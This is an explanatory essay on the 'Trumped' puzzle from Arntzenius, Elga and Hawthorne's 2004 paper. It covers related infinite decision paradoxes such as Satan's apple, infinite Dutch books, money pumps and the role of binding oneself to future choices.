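# Trumped: an infinite sequence of good offers that ends in hell

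## The offers, what they add up to, and the first diagnosis

Trumped is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how people ought to choose given what they want and believe. It opens Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, a 2004 paper in the philosophy journal *Mind*. The paper presents six similar stories in which somebody takes a series of offers that each look good but together leave them worse off.

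In Trumped, a man called Donald has just arrived in Purgatory, and God offers him a deal. If Donald spends tomorrow in Hell, he may spend the next two days in Heaven before returning to Purgatory for good. If he declines, he stays in Purgatory for good. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so Donald accepts. The next evening, as Donald leaves Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell, which would bring the total he is owed to four. The same reasoning favours this deal, so Donald accepts again. God makes the same offer every evening, and Donald always accepts. Since the days in Heaven start only when he stops accepting, he spends eternity in Hell. Arntzenius and colleagues ask where he went wrong.

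### The arithmetic

Decision theorists measure how much someone wants an outcome with a number called its utility. Say a day in Heaven is worth +1 to Donald, a day in Purgatory 0, and a day in Hell −1. If he accepts *n* offers and refuses the next one, he spends *n* days in Hell and 2*n* days in Heaven, so his total utility is 2*n* − *n* = *n*.

| Offers accepted before he refuses | Days in Hell | Days in Heaven | In Purgatory from day | Total |
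|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 | +2 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 31 | +10 |
| 365 | 365 | 730 | 1,096 | +365 |
| all of them | every day | 0 | never | no finite total |

Stopping after eleven offers beats stopping after ten by one point, stopping after twelve beats stopping after eleven, and so on. Donald has no best stopping point, because the next one is always better.

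Suppose Donald has accepted ten offers. If he refuses the next one, he spends days 11 to 30 in Heaven. If he accepts it, he spends day 11 in Hell instead, which loses him 2 points, and days 31, 32 and 33 in Heaven instead of Purgatory, which gains him 3, so he ends up one point ahead. The loss comes tomorrow and the gain about three weeks later. After a thousand offers, the gain is more than five years away. Each acceptance still adds one point, as it did on the second evening, but he has to wait longer for the gain each time.

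The puzzle assumes that a day in Heaven is worth the same to Donald whenever it comes. If he instead gave each day one per cent less weight than the day before, his total would peak at the twentieth offer, and he would do best to stop there.

A man who accepts every offer spends every day in Hell. At −1 per day, his running total eventually falls below any given number. *Naturalism versus unbounded (or unmaximisable) utility options*, a LessWrong post that retells the story, treats the total as minus infinity. That value matters little, because we can compare the days one at a time. A man who stops after ten offers spends ten days in Hell, the next twenty in Heaven, and the rest in Purgatory. He is never worse off on any day than the man who accepts everything, and from day 11 on he is always better off. Stopping after any other number of offers is also never worse on any day and is always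 better once the days in Hell are over. Refusing the first offer is better on every day, since it involves no days in Hell.

So the totals grow without limit, but accepting every offer, which one might expect to be the best option, is the worst. In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) call this a discontinuity at infinity, meaning that a sequence of choices converges on a limit choice worth far less than the values along the way would lead one to expect.

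There can be no best choice even when the totals don't grow without limit. In a companion case from the LessWrong post, someone may name any real number *r* above zero and receives a utility of 1 − *r*. Nobody can get more than 1, but anyone who names *r* would have done better to name half of *r*. In both cases, every option has a better one.

### Earlier versions

Philosophers had been telling stories like this for about twenty years. In 1983 John Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter wine, which keeps improving forever, and asked when one should drink it. Whenever you drink it, waiting longer would have been better, but if you never drink it, the wine is wasted. The curiosities website Futility Closet reprints the question in *Alcohol Problem* (2013).

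Edward Gracely's Devil's offer, from 1988, adds Hell and an element of chance. The usual rule for choices involving chance is to choose the act with the greatest expected utility, which is found by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Jordan (1998), in *Pascal's Wager Revisited*, applies this rule to whether to carry an umbrella, weighing the benefits, adjusted for their probabilities, against the drawbacks of carrying it or leaving it behind. In Gracely's case, Ms. C is in Hell, and the devil will let her play once for a place in Heaven. Her chance of winning is 1/2 if she plays today and 2/3 if she plays tomorrow, and it keeps rising, but if she loses, she stays in Hell for ever. According to Futility Closet's *The Devil's Game*, her chance after a year is about 0.997268, and waiting one more day would add only about 0.000007. But the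 prize is infinite joy, so even that small increase is worth infinitely much, while one more day of torment is a finite loss. The same reasoning tells her to wait every day, so she never plays.

Gracely's version is weaker than Donald's in one respect. Even a half chance of an infinite prize has infinite expected utility, so strictly, playing today and playing in a year have the same expected utility, and Ms. C has no reason under the rule to wait. The puzzle requires a further principle, that a better chance of the same prize is better, which is hard to deny. Trumped doesn't need this principle, since it involves no chance and every stopping point has an ordinary finite total.

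Trumped also comes from trouble with infinite expectations, since it modifies a puzzle in Arntzenius and McCarthy's *The two envelope paradox and infinite expectations* (1997). In the two envelope paradox, one envelope holds twice as much money as the other. If yours holds *x*, the other holds 2*x* or half of *x*, and if these are equally likely, it is worth 1.25*x* on average. It seems you should swap, and then by the same argument swap back. *Tacitly Infinite Decision Problems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that there are ways of filling the envelopes on which swapping really does look better for every amount you might be holding, yet isn't better overall, because both envelopes have infinite expected value. Donald's offers are similar in that something is favourable in each case taken by itself but not when the cases are taken together.

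Arntzenius and colleagues also cite a more realistic case of this kind from Landesman's *When to terminate a charitable trust?* (1995). The money in the trust grows faster than the poverty it is meant to relieve, so whatever payout date the founder sets, a later one would have helped more people. *The philanthropist's paradox*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that trustees told to invest until the money can do the most good will never give any of it away. The post mentions two exceptions. The fund might grow large enough to solve all the world's problems, or the universe might be about to end. Either would give the trustees a last sensible date for paying out, which Donald does not have.

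The most similar puzzle, "Rouble trouble", is in the 2004 paper itself and fits the whole infinite series of offers into an hour. Donald pays the Bank of Russia a million dollars for the right to receive its offers. At 12:00 the Bank gives him roubles number 1 to 10, on condition that he burns the lowest-numbered rouble he has, which is number 1. At 12:30 he gets ten more and burns number 2. At 12:45 he gets another ten and burns number 3, and the offers continue until one o'clock, with each interval half as long as the last. Each offer leaves him nine roubles richer, so after *n* offers he holds 9*n* roubles, numbered *n* + 1 to 10*n*. At one o'clock he holds none, because he burned each rouble *n* at the *n*th offer. When Donald protests that his pile kept growing, a Russian official agrees and replies that "some functions are not continuous".

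An earlier version of the story, in Barrett and Arntzenius's *An Infinite Decision Puzzle* (1999), makes the problem starker. The agent repeatedly chooses between taking one dollar bill and taking a larger number of bills but giving up the lowest-numbered bill to be destroyed. In the first round, the larger offer gives a net profit of three dollars, compared with one dollar for the smaller. An agent who takes the larger profit every time ends up with nothing, while one who always takes the smaller profit ends up with infinitely many bills. Pulier and Machina tried to dissolve the puzzle in 2000. Barrett and Arntzenius replied in *Why the Infinite Decision Puzzle is Puzzling* (2002) that both had misunderstood how the puzzle works, as well as supertasks, which are infinitely many tasks completed in a finite time.

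Trumped doesn't need a supertask, because Donald gets one offer a day. This also means he never reaches a moment like one o'clock, when the loss becomes apparent. He spends eternity in Hell, and every evening God owes him more days in Heaven than the evening before.

### What Donald overlooks

Arntzenius and colleagues set aside two quick answers before giving their own. The first is to declare that decision theory doesn't apply to infinite cases, or that rational people must have an upper limit on their utilities. They keep this as a last resort, because such bans look ad hoc and wouldn't show what the six puzzles have in common. The second is to grant that each of Donald's choices was rational and say that only the whole sequence was irrational. They reply that people face particular decisions at particular times, so a rule about whole sequences would give Donald no motive to do anything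 different on any given evening. They want to handle the puzzles by applying ordinary decision theory carefully.

The first diagnosis is that Donald weighs each offer on its own, without asking which later offers he will accept. But his fate depends on his complete pattern of acceptances and refusals (his profile), and an offer that is good by itself can be bad in combination with others. If Donald is going to refuse tomorrow, accepting tonight gains him a point. If he is going to accept every later offer, the two days in Heaven that he earns tonight will never arrive.

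Arntzenius and colleagues answer that the puzzle as they told it doesn't settle how Donald should take those later choices into account, because it doesn't specify what happens after a refusal. Suppose that God returns whenever Donald has used up his days in Heaven, and resumes the offers. Then Donald can accept once, refuse the next evening, enjoy his two days in Heaven and accept again. His days run Hell, Heaven, Heaven, Hell, Heaven, Heaven, and he gains a point every three days for ever. Holding out for longer stretches in Heaven wouldn't help. If he accepted ten offers before each refusal, he would gain ten points every thirty days, which is the same rate, and would have to spend ten days in Hell first. So if God keeps coming back, Donald has an easy and pleasant policy, because he forfeits nothing by refusing.

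Suppose instead that the first refusal ends the offers for good. Donald can then cash in only once, the cycle is unavailable, and refusing at any point means giving up all the better totals further down the table. This final-refusal version is much harder and needs its own treatment.

What Donald knows also matters. If God had told him that there would be exactly a hundred offers, he would be right to accept every one, and he would leave Hell with two hundred days in Heaven ahead of him. His evening-by-evening reasoning is harmless as long as the offers run out. *Deciding and time* (2014), which adapts the 2004 analysis to Gracely's devil, considers a player who doesn't realise that her choices will never end. Maximising utility seems to lead her into the trap, but the paper concludes that the paradox is only apparent.

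Tonight's choice may also be connected with the later ones, and decision theorists disagree about which connections count. Causal decision theory weighs what an act would bring about, while evidential decision theory weighs what it is evidence for. Clark (2012), in *Paradoxes from A to Z*, discusses an example of Nicholas Rescher's in which the two theories lead to different choices. You have eaten an apple that Dr Psycho may have poisoned, and he offers you a pill that is deadly by itself but is an antidote to the poison, with minor side effects. He poisoned the apple if and only if he predicted that you would take the pill, and he is a good predictor. Not taking the pill is therefore evidence that the apple was harmless, which on the evidential view is a reason not to take it. But nothing you do now can change the apple, so on the causal view, which Clark favours here, you should take the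 pill if you think the apple clearly more likely poisoned than not. Donald could be in a similar position. Accepting tonight might be a sign that he is the sort of man who always accepts, without causing him to accept tomorrow. Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists and would give that sign no weight.

They count the oversight as a real answer to the puzzle in its original form, though they call it unsatisfying. One option dominates another if it does better whatever else the agent chooses and whatever else happens. Donald's mistake is to treat accepting as if it were dominant. In Rouble trouble, if he is going to accept infinitely many later offers, he ends up with ashes whether or not he takes the first one. In Trumped, if God keeps coming back and Donald will accept every later offer regardless, refusing tonight is better, because he gets the Heaven he has already earned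 before the endless Hell begins. Once somebody points out the mistake, there is not much left to explain.

That would not help someone who had considered all the other offers and correctly found that each one was worth taking whatever she did about the rest. Arntzenius and colleagues thought they could construct such a case, using an apple that Satan has cut into infinitely many pieces.

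## Why good offers can make a bad package

Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many slices, and Eve may take whichever she likes. If she takes finitely many, nothing bad happens. If she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden of Eden for greed, though she still gets to eat her slices. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) values slice 1, which is half the apple, at 1/2 for Eve, slice 2 at 1/4, slice 3 at 1/8, and so on, and expulsion at −10. The first *n* slices are then worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so ten slices give her about 0.999. The whole apple is worth 1, so taking every slice gives her 1 − 10 = −9, whereas taking none gives her 0.

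Satan advises Eve to think about one slice at a time. If she is going to take infinitely many of the other slices, she will lose her place in the Garden whatever she does about slice 1. If she is going to take only finitely many of the others, taking slice 1 as well keeps the total finite, and she stays. Either way, slice 1 gains her 1/2. The same reasoning applies to slice 2, which gains her 1/4, to slice 3, which gains her 1/8, and to every other slice, because a single slice never makes the difference between a finite number and an infinite one. Taking each slice dominates refusing it, so Eve takes them all and God throws her out.

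Donald's mistake was to ignore the other offers. Eve has considered every possible combination of them, and each of her comparisons is correct.

### Choosing everything at once

Arntzenius and colleagues treat the story as two different problems, depending on whether Eve decides about the slices one after another or all at once. In the all-at-once version, a single decision settles her whole profile. Satan claims that the profile she picks must include slice 1, since taking it dominates refusing it, and must include every other slice for the same reason.

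This kind of inference is usually sound. The paper's example is dressing for a party. You have finitely many shoes, socks, trousers and so on, and your green trousers go better than any other pair with whatever else you might wear, so you should pick an outfit with the green trousers. This is because there are finitely many outfits, so at least one of them is best, and you ought to choose one of the best. Any outfit without the green trousers would be improved by swapping them in, so all the best outfits include them.

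The proof requires a best outfit, but Eve has no best profile. If she takes infinitely many slices, she is expelled and ends up with −9 at most, which is worse than taking nothing. If she takes only finitely many, she could do better by taking one more. Satan has shown that every profile without slice 1 is worse than some profile with it. If there were a best profile, it would therefore include slice 1, and Eve would have a reason to insist on that slice. But every profile with slice 1 is also worse than some other profile.

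Having infinitely many slices isn't enough to make the package bad. If God dropped the penalty, taking the whole apple would be the best profile, worth 1, and Satan's advice would be sound. Even with the penalty, following his advice gives the best of the disastrous profiles. Taking the whole apple is worth −9, while taking everything except slice 1 is worth −9.5. But Satan never compares the disastrous profiles with the harmless ones, because changing one slice can't turn one kind into the other.

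Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality does not require people to choose their dominant options in infinite cases. They argue for this partly by reductio. If rationality did require it, Eve would have to take every slice, which is absurd when she could do better by taking none.

Arntzenius and colleagues think Eve has no best choice, because whatever she picks, she could have picked something better. They suggest ranking her options instead. Five slices are better than four, four are better than none, and none is better than all of them. Because Eve's harmless totals never reach 1, they can also offer a vague guideline to take a very large finite number of slices. The first twenty would leave her less than a millionth short of 1.

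Donald wouldn't have even that guideline if he could fix his stopping point on the first evening, because his totals have no upper limit. However many offers he chose to accept, other choices would give totals higher by as much as you like. Meacham prefers a theory that still identifies permissible acts, so for such cases he adopts a rule that permits any act within a tiny margin of the upper limit or, where there is no limit, any act above some very high threshold. The rule is convenient, but nothing in the agent's preferences determines the margin or the threshold.

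Another question is what would make someone ask for one number rather than another. Arntzenius and colleagues compare this to Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally attractive bales of hay. We expect it to go to one of them rather than starve.

### A sequence that climbs to the worst place

Dominance can't be the whole explanation, because accepting doesn't dominate refusing for Donald. His case and Eve's share the discontinuity at infinity that Bartha, Barker and Hájek describe in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*. In such a discontinuity, some option *x* is worse than *x*₁, which is worse than *x*₂, which is worse than *x*₃, and so on, yet the sequence *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, … converges to *x*.

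Here *x* is taking every slice, and *xₙ* is taking the first *n*. The profile *x*₁₀ agrees with *x* about the first ten slices, *x*₁₀₀ about the first hundred, and for any slice you name, all the profiles from some point on agree with *x*. In that sense they get closer and closer to *x*. Their values, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, approach 1, but the value of *x* is −9. In Trumped, *x* is accepting for ever and *xₙ* is accepting *n* offers and then refusing. The man who accepts a thousand offers and the man who accepts them all spend their first thousand days identically. As *n* grows, the two lives match for longer, and the total for the man who stops keeps going up.

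This resembles a well-known defect in preferences. Somebody who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has cyclic preferences, and the standard complaint is that other people can exploit them. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic choosing between a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers the more prestigious post when the two are one rank apart, but prefers the better-paid one when choosing between the top and bottom ranks. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each of three swaps, from full professor to assistant, from assistant to associate, and from associate back to full. The academic ends up with the original contract and $60 less. This is a money pump, a series of trades that the agent prefers at each step but that leaves her paying for something she could have kept for free.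 Philosophers use money pumps to argue that the preferences behind them are irrational.

Eve's preferences are not circular in this way, since any finite list of her options can be ordered from worst to best. But an infinite series of trades can still bring her back to where she started. Suppose she holds a contract to take the whole apple. She may swap it for slice 1 alone for a fee of 1/4, then add slice 2 for 1/8, slice 3 for 1/16, and so on, with the trades speeding up so that they all finish within an hour. Every trade leaves her better off even after the fee. At the end of the hour she has the whole apple again, will be expelled, and has paid 1/2 in fees.

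Yet there is nothing obviously wrong with liking apple and wanting to stay in the Garden. If sensible preferences can be money-pumped, then being open to a money pump doesn't show that someone's preferences are irrational. Bartha, Barker and Hájek consider several ways Eve might escape, including binding herself in advance, and conclude that if these fail, the examples show that money-pump arguments are invalid. Gustafsson, who relies on such arguments, replies that agents with foresight escape even when the series of offers is infinite.

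Kowalczyk (2021), in *Transfinitely Transitive Value*, draws the opposite conclusion from such loops. He argues that a sequence of ever better things shouldn't converge on something worse than its first member, and supports this with a two-step money pump. A trader offers someone every option in the loop, then offers her the next better one than whichever she picked, for a small payment. Eve might pick the first ten slices and then pay a little for the eleventh, when she could have picked eleven for nothing.

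The same trick works on anyone invited to name a whole number of dollars, who certainly isn't irrational for preferring more money. Kowalczyk replies that the dollar amounts grow without limit and don't converge on anything, and he allows that choosing from such a set may be an insoluble problem. He expects choice to be possible when the set of options is compact, which means that every sequence drawn from it has a subsequence converging on something in the set. That is reasonable, but Eve's case counts against it. The profiles *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, … together with *x* form a compact set, if closeness means agreeing about more and more slices, and none of them is best. To save the principle, one would have to find a fault in Eve's preferences, and it is hard to see what that would be. Kowalczyk himself is arguing against theories on which adding a miserable life to the world can make it better,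 and it is easier to believe that those theories are at fault.

### Bets that lose together

Arntzenius and colleagues apply the lesson of the apple to gambling. In "Trouble in St. Petersburg", a puzzle they take from Vann McGee, a shady character, Ivan, tells a rich man, Bill, that he will toss a fair coin until it lands tails. Ivan offers Bill an infinite list of bets on when that will happen. Each extra dollar is worth the same to Bill, however many he has. The table shows his winnings and losses in dollars.

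| | First tails on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | On toss 4 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | |
| Bet 1 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +9 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | −10 | +21 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | −22 | +45 | 0.0625 |
| Bet 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −46 | 0.03125 |
| All the bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Bet 5 also pays $93 if the first tails comes on toss 5, and the list continues in the same way. Bet 1 loses $1 if tails never comes, which has probability zero. From Bet 2 onwards, Bill is half as likely to win as to lose, but he wins slightly more than twice what he would lose, so every bet is worth taking. The expected gains add up to $2. Yet if he takes all the bets, he loses exactly $1 whatever the coin does. For example, if the first tails comes on toss 3, he wins $21 on Bet 3 and loses $22 on Bet 4.

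If Bill takes only the first ten bets, he has one chance in 1,024 of winning $3,069, and otherwise almost certainly loses $1. His expected gain is just under $2. An eleventh bet roughly doubles the prize and halves the chance of winning it. Each further bet makes the big win larger and less likely, and taking all of them removes it altogether, much as Donald keeps postponing his days in Heaven and never gets any. The first *n* bets have an expected value of 2 − 1/2ⁿ, but all of them together have an expected value of −1, which is the same pattern as with the apple.

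Once again there is no best profile. Bill's options are also harder to rank than Eve's, because some have no expected value. If he takes only the odd-numbered bets and adds up his prospects toss by toss, the running total goes 1.5, −1, 1.625, −1.25, and keeps swinging. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that such a profile can't in general be compared with others.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one, but that together guarantee a loss. Like money pumps, Dutch books are used as evidence of irrationality. The usual argument is that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a losing set of bets. Arntzenius and colleagues think the best form of the argument concerns the agent's judgments more than her money. By judging each bet favourable, she commits herself to judging the package favourable, but she can work out that the package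 loses.

The inference from an infinite Dutch book to a conflict in the agent's judgments assumes that favourable bets always add up to a favourable package. This assumption is called the Bet Agglomeration Principle. The corresponding principle for deals that involve no chance is false, because Eve is right to judge that each slice is worth taking and that the whole apple is not. "Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding" argues that this gives us every reason to expect the principle to fail for bets too, so an infinite Dutch book reveals no such conflict. The argument doesn't apply to finite Dutch books, since with finitely many bets there is always a best package.

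They also point out that odd things happen with infinite amounts of money even when nobody gambles. If an infinite line of people is numbered 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each person *n* hands $*n* to the person before, everyone ends up a dollar richer. Person 5, for example, pays $5 and receives $6.

### Unlimited utilities and infinite lotteries

The standard remedy for Bill's trouble is to require that rational people have bounded utilities, meaning there is a limit to how much they can value anything. Ivan needs ever larger prizes to keep his list going, so a limit would stop him. Arntzenius and colleagues reject the requirement because some sensible preferences have no such limit. Their example is Methuselah, who seems perfectly coherent. He would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance of living longer, however small, provided the chance was of enough extra years. If the dollar is worth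 one point to him and the chance is one in a million, those years must be worth more than a million points. Since this holds for every chance, his utilities have no ceiling.

A ceiling also wouldn't help Eve, whose utilities all lie between −10 and 1. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Trust in Bayes*, gives a similar example. Someone who can never value anything at more than a dollar can still be offered 50 cents today or 75 cents tomorrow, then tomorrow be offered the 75 cents or 87.5 cents a day later, and so on, and may wait for ever. He adds that since the value of taking all of Ivan's bets isn't the limit of the values of taking finitely many, the right decision about all of them needn't be the limit of the right decisions about finitely many. A commenter on the post objects that bounded utilities guarantee that the expected values of separate bets add up correctly, so someone who judges bets one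 by one can't go wrong. This helps with bets like Ivan's, whose payoffs add up, but not with a penalty like Eve's, which doesn't belong to any particular slice.

Arntzenius and colleagues use the same reasoning against a rule about probability. Countable additivity says that the probability that one of a list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities, even if the list is infinite. This rules out a fair lottery over all whole numbers. The probabilities would sum to zero if each number had probability zero, and to infinity if each had the same ordinary positive probability.

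In the paper's story, God is going to pick one of infinitely many planets, and the archangel Gabriel thinks each is equally likely, with an infinitesimal probability, smaller than any ordinary fraction but not zero. Satan offers him a bet on each planet. In the bet on planet 1, Gabriel pays $2 if God picks it and receives 50 cents otherwise. The possible loss is $2 in every bet, but the possible gain halves each time, to 25 cents for planet 2, 12.5 cents for planet 3, and so on. Each bet looks excellent, but if Gabriel takes them all, he must lose $2 on one of them and win less than $1 in total on the rest. This is the traditional Dutch book argument for countable additivity. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that Gabriel should take some large finite number of the bets, and that there may be nothing wrong with his beliefs.

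They admit that letting him keep those beliefs has a drawback. Gabriel thinks the probability that God will pick an odd-numbered planet is 1/2. Suppose the planets are divided into groups of three, {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8}, {5, 10, 12} and so on, each with one odd number and two even ones. Whichever group Gabriel learns the chosen planet is in, his probability for an odd number will fall to 1/3. So he knows today that the news will lower his confidence. This violates Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which requires your confidence in something now to equal the confidence you expect to have later. Gabriel could even choose how far his confidence falls by changing the groups. With groups of five that each contain one odd number, it would fall to 1/5.

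Philosophers already knew that Reflection can fail for people who expect to forget things or become irrational. Gabriel expects neither, and he updates his beliefs by the standard rule, which is why Arntzenius and colleagues call his case more shocking. They accept this failure of Reflection partly because requiring countable additivity wouldn't remove every such case. Similar cases arise with a dart thrown at a board, where the possible landing points form a continuum. Excluding those too would require denying that people can have definite degrees of belief conditional on events of probability zero, such as the dart's landing on a particular line.

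The physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom Yudkowsky quotes with approval, thought that such cases come from careless use of infinity, and that probability theory may use an infinite set only as the limit of a sequence of finite ones. For Gabriel, this means starting with a finite set, such as the first hundred planets. They contain twenty-five complete groups, which use up all fifty even numbers but only twenty-five of the odd ones. The other twenty-five odd planets belong to groups whose even members lie beyond planet 100. Learning the group would therefore sometimes make Gabriel certain of an odd number, and his confidence in an odd number would stay at 1/2 on average. The leftover planets disappear only if one starts with the infinite set. This explains where the oddity comes from, but it persuades only those who already agree that infinite sets must be treated as limits of finite ones.

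*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) challenges unbounded utilities more directly, without using an infinite list of options. Its character Lin values money as Bill does. She owns a ticket for the St Petersburg gamble, in which a coin is flipped until it lands heads. The ticket pays $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible number of flips adds a dollar to the expected value, so the ticket is worth more to Lin than any finite sum, though it is sure to pay only a finite one. A stranger across town offers her $100 plus a ticket for a separate gamble of the same kind in exchange for hers. Lin pays $50 for the round trip. On the doorstep, she learns that the stranger's ticket will pay $16. She would rather keep her own ticket than have $116, so she goes home. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket paid, and she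 is $50 worse off than if she had stayed home.

Eve can defend her choice by saying that every option open to her is worse than some other. Lin can't, because staying at home was better than what she did, and no other plan was sure to beat it. Russell and Isaacs attribute Lin's trouble to her violating what they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if a question has countably many possible answers, and you would prefer one option to another whichever answer you learned, you should already prefer it. Lin would prefer her own ticket if she learned what the stranger's pays, and the stranger's if she learned what her own pays, so the principle would require her to prefer each to the other. The principle also rules out Methuselah's preferences, at least if no finite lifespan is infinitely better for him than a dollar. Even so, Russell and Isaacs find his preferences reasonable,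 and they end by saying they are not sure what to think.

Arntzenius and colleagues have a defence for people in Lin's position that doesn't involve infinity. Lin decides twice, once at home and once on the doorstep, and at home she can't make sure that she will go through with the swap.

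## Deciding one offer at a time without being able to bind oneself

In the one-at-a-time version of the apple, Eve decides about slice 1, then slice 2, and so on, faster and faster, so that she has made all the decisions within an hour. The speed matters because if Satan offered her one slice a day, she could go on taking slices for ever without ever having taken infinitely many. Rubio (2017), in *God Meets Satan's Apple*, calls spacing out the offers like this a pseudo-solution, because it fails in other stories with the same structure. In one, taken from Bartha, Barker and Hájek, Saint Peter lets you choose how many days you will spend in Heaven by making a tick mark for each day in an infinitely long notebook, but you have to make the marks in Hell. Anyone who goes on making them for ever stays in Hell for ever, as Donald does.

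According to Arntzenius and colleagues, what Eve should do depends on whether she can bind herself, which means irrevocably committing now to a course of future choices, and on how she expects her choice about one slice to affect her later choices.

### Three versions of Eve

If Eve can bind herself, she can commit at the start to taking the first million slices and no others. She then has no decisions left to make, so her position is much the same as in the all-at-once version. No plan is best, but she can easily pick a good one.

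Now suppose that Eve can't bind herself, but is confident that if she takes slice 1 she will take all the others, and if she refuses it she will refuse all the others. She should refuse it, since eating none of the apple is better than eating all of it and being expelled. Satan's argument compared taking slice 1 with refusing it while holding her other choices fixed, but this Eve has no reason to hold them fixed.

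The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues that the link between Eve's choices would have to be extremely robust. Suppose that after refusing slice 1, she still has a one in ten million chance of taking each later slice, independently of the others. She then has about a 63 per cent chance of taking at least one of the next ten million slices. Because infinitely many slices always remain, she will take infinitely many with probability 1, and God will expel her whatever she did about slice 1. A binding commitment with a small, constant chance of failing at each slice would not protect her either, though one whose chance of failure halved with each slice would almost certainly fail only finitely often.

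In the final-refusal version of Trumped, Donald would benefit from sometimes refusing by accident. If he intends to accept every offer but has a one-in-a-thousand chance each evening of refusing by mistake, he will leave Hell with probability 1. He will accept an average of 999 offers first, for an average total of +999. A smaller chance of a mistake would raise that average, as long as the chance wasn't zero.

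In the remaining, no-influence case, Eve can't bind herself and is always sure that her present choice has no effect on her later ones. She can therefore treat those choices as fixed, and Satan's argument holds for every slice. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take the whole apple and so get herself expelled. They stand by this conclusion, though they admit that it seems unwelcome.

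### Plans, advisors and evidence

If Eve can revoke a plan, making it doesn't change which choice is better when the time comes. Suppose she announces that she will take a million slices and then stop. After the millionth, she will still be free to take another, and she will have the same reason to take it as she had to take the others.

Reconsidering whole plans at each slice doesn't help either. Rubio discusses a rule, also from Bartha, Barker and Hájek, that forbids an act if an alternative belongs to a plan better than every plan containing the act. Unlike Satan's reasoning, this rule doesn't hold Eve's later choices fixed. But it still forbids her to refuse slice 1, because every plan without that slice is worth less than 1/2, and taking slices 1 and 2 is worth 3/4. Once she has taken slice 1, every plan without slice 2 is worth less than 3/4, and taking the first three slices is worth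 7/8, so she may not refuse slice 2 either. The same argument applies at every later slice, so Eve never stops, even though she always has an excellent plan to stop later.

To make their conclusion easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve as the decision-maker with infinitely many advisors, one for each slice, who care only about her interests. They sit in separate cubicles and decide at the same time. Advisor 37 is certain that he can't influence the others, and we can even imagine that they have all decided already. Satan's argument then applies to him, so he should tell Eve to take slice 37, and every other advisor should do the same for his own slice. The advisors are all sensible and well-meaning, but they can't coordinate.

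The comparison works only if Eve has as little influence over her later selves as the advisors have over each other. By stipulation she has none, but most people have some, since deciding to stop usually makes them at least somewhat more likely to stop.

An evidential decision theorist might instead advise the man in cubicle 37 to refuse his slice. If he thinks the other advisors are like him, refusing makes him more confident that they are refusing too, and the evidential theorist counts this as a reason to refuse. Arntzenius and colleagues, as causal decision theorists, reject this reasoning. The advice also depends on the advisors being alike. Meacham describes an Eve who follows evidential decision theory but doesn't regard her choices as evidence about one another, and she takes every slice too.

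People have long thought that binding helps those who expect their values to become distorted, such as Ulysses sailing towards the Sirens. Eve needs to bind herself as much as he did, even though her values never change and she reasons correctly throughout. Arntzenius and colleagues say that people like her suffer because they cannot bind themselves, and that this inability is not a failure of rationality.

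### Can a series of choices be irrational when none of them is?

Arntzenius and colleagues reject the view that Eve's whole series of choices is irrational even though each choice is rational. Their reason, as with Donald, is that a rule about whole series gives nobody a motive at any particular moment.

Arntzenius and colleagues test their view on a man called Fred, who has to say "0" or "1" on an infinite series of occasions and wins a big prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time. He says "0" every time and wins nothing. It is more tempting to call Fred irrational in this case, since he never had a reason to prefer "0". They say that whether he was irrational depends on what he could have done at the start. If he could have formed an intention to keep saying "1", and this would have made him more likely to win, he was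 irrational not to form it. If he couldn't, or if he formed it and was unlucky, he made no irrational decision. Any irrationality therefore lies in a particular decision at a particular time.

*Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (Hedden 2013) defends the same view across a range of cases. In one, taken from Derek Parfit, a left-wing Russian nobleman of 20 knows that he will be right-wing by 60. He signs a contract to give $50,000 of a future inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he gives another $50,000 to right-wing ones, so the gifts cancel out. At both ages he would rather make neither gift than both, but at each age he prefers to make the gift he can make then, whatever he does at the other age. Hedden compares this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. We don't usually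 call the pair of prisoners irrational, and Hedden thinks we shouldn't call the young and old nobleman irrational either.

Hedden's reason is that rationality can only require decisions that a person is able to make at the time. If a hiker seriously doubts that she can get across a raging creek, it would be bizarre to call her irrational for looking for another crossing, even if she could get across. Similarly, at slice 1 Eve can't perform the whole series of taking a million slices and then stopping. She can only decide to perform it, and how good that decision is depends on whether she expects to carry it out. If she does, she ought to make that decision. If she then changes her mind at the million-and-first slice, both decisions may have been rational.

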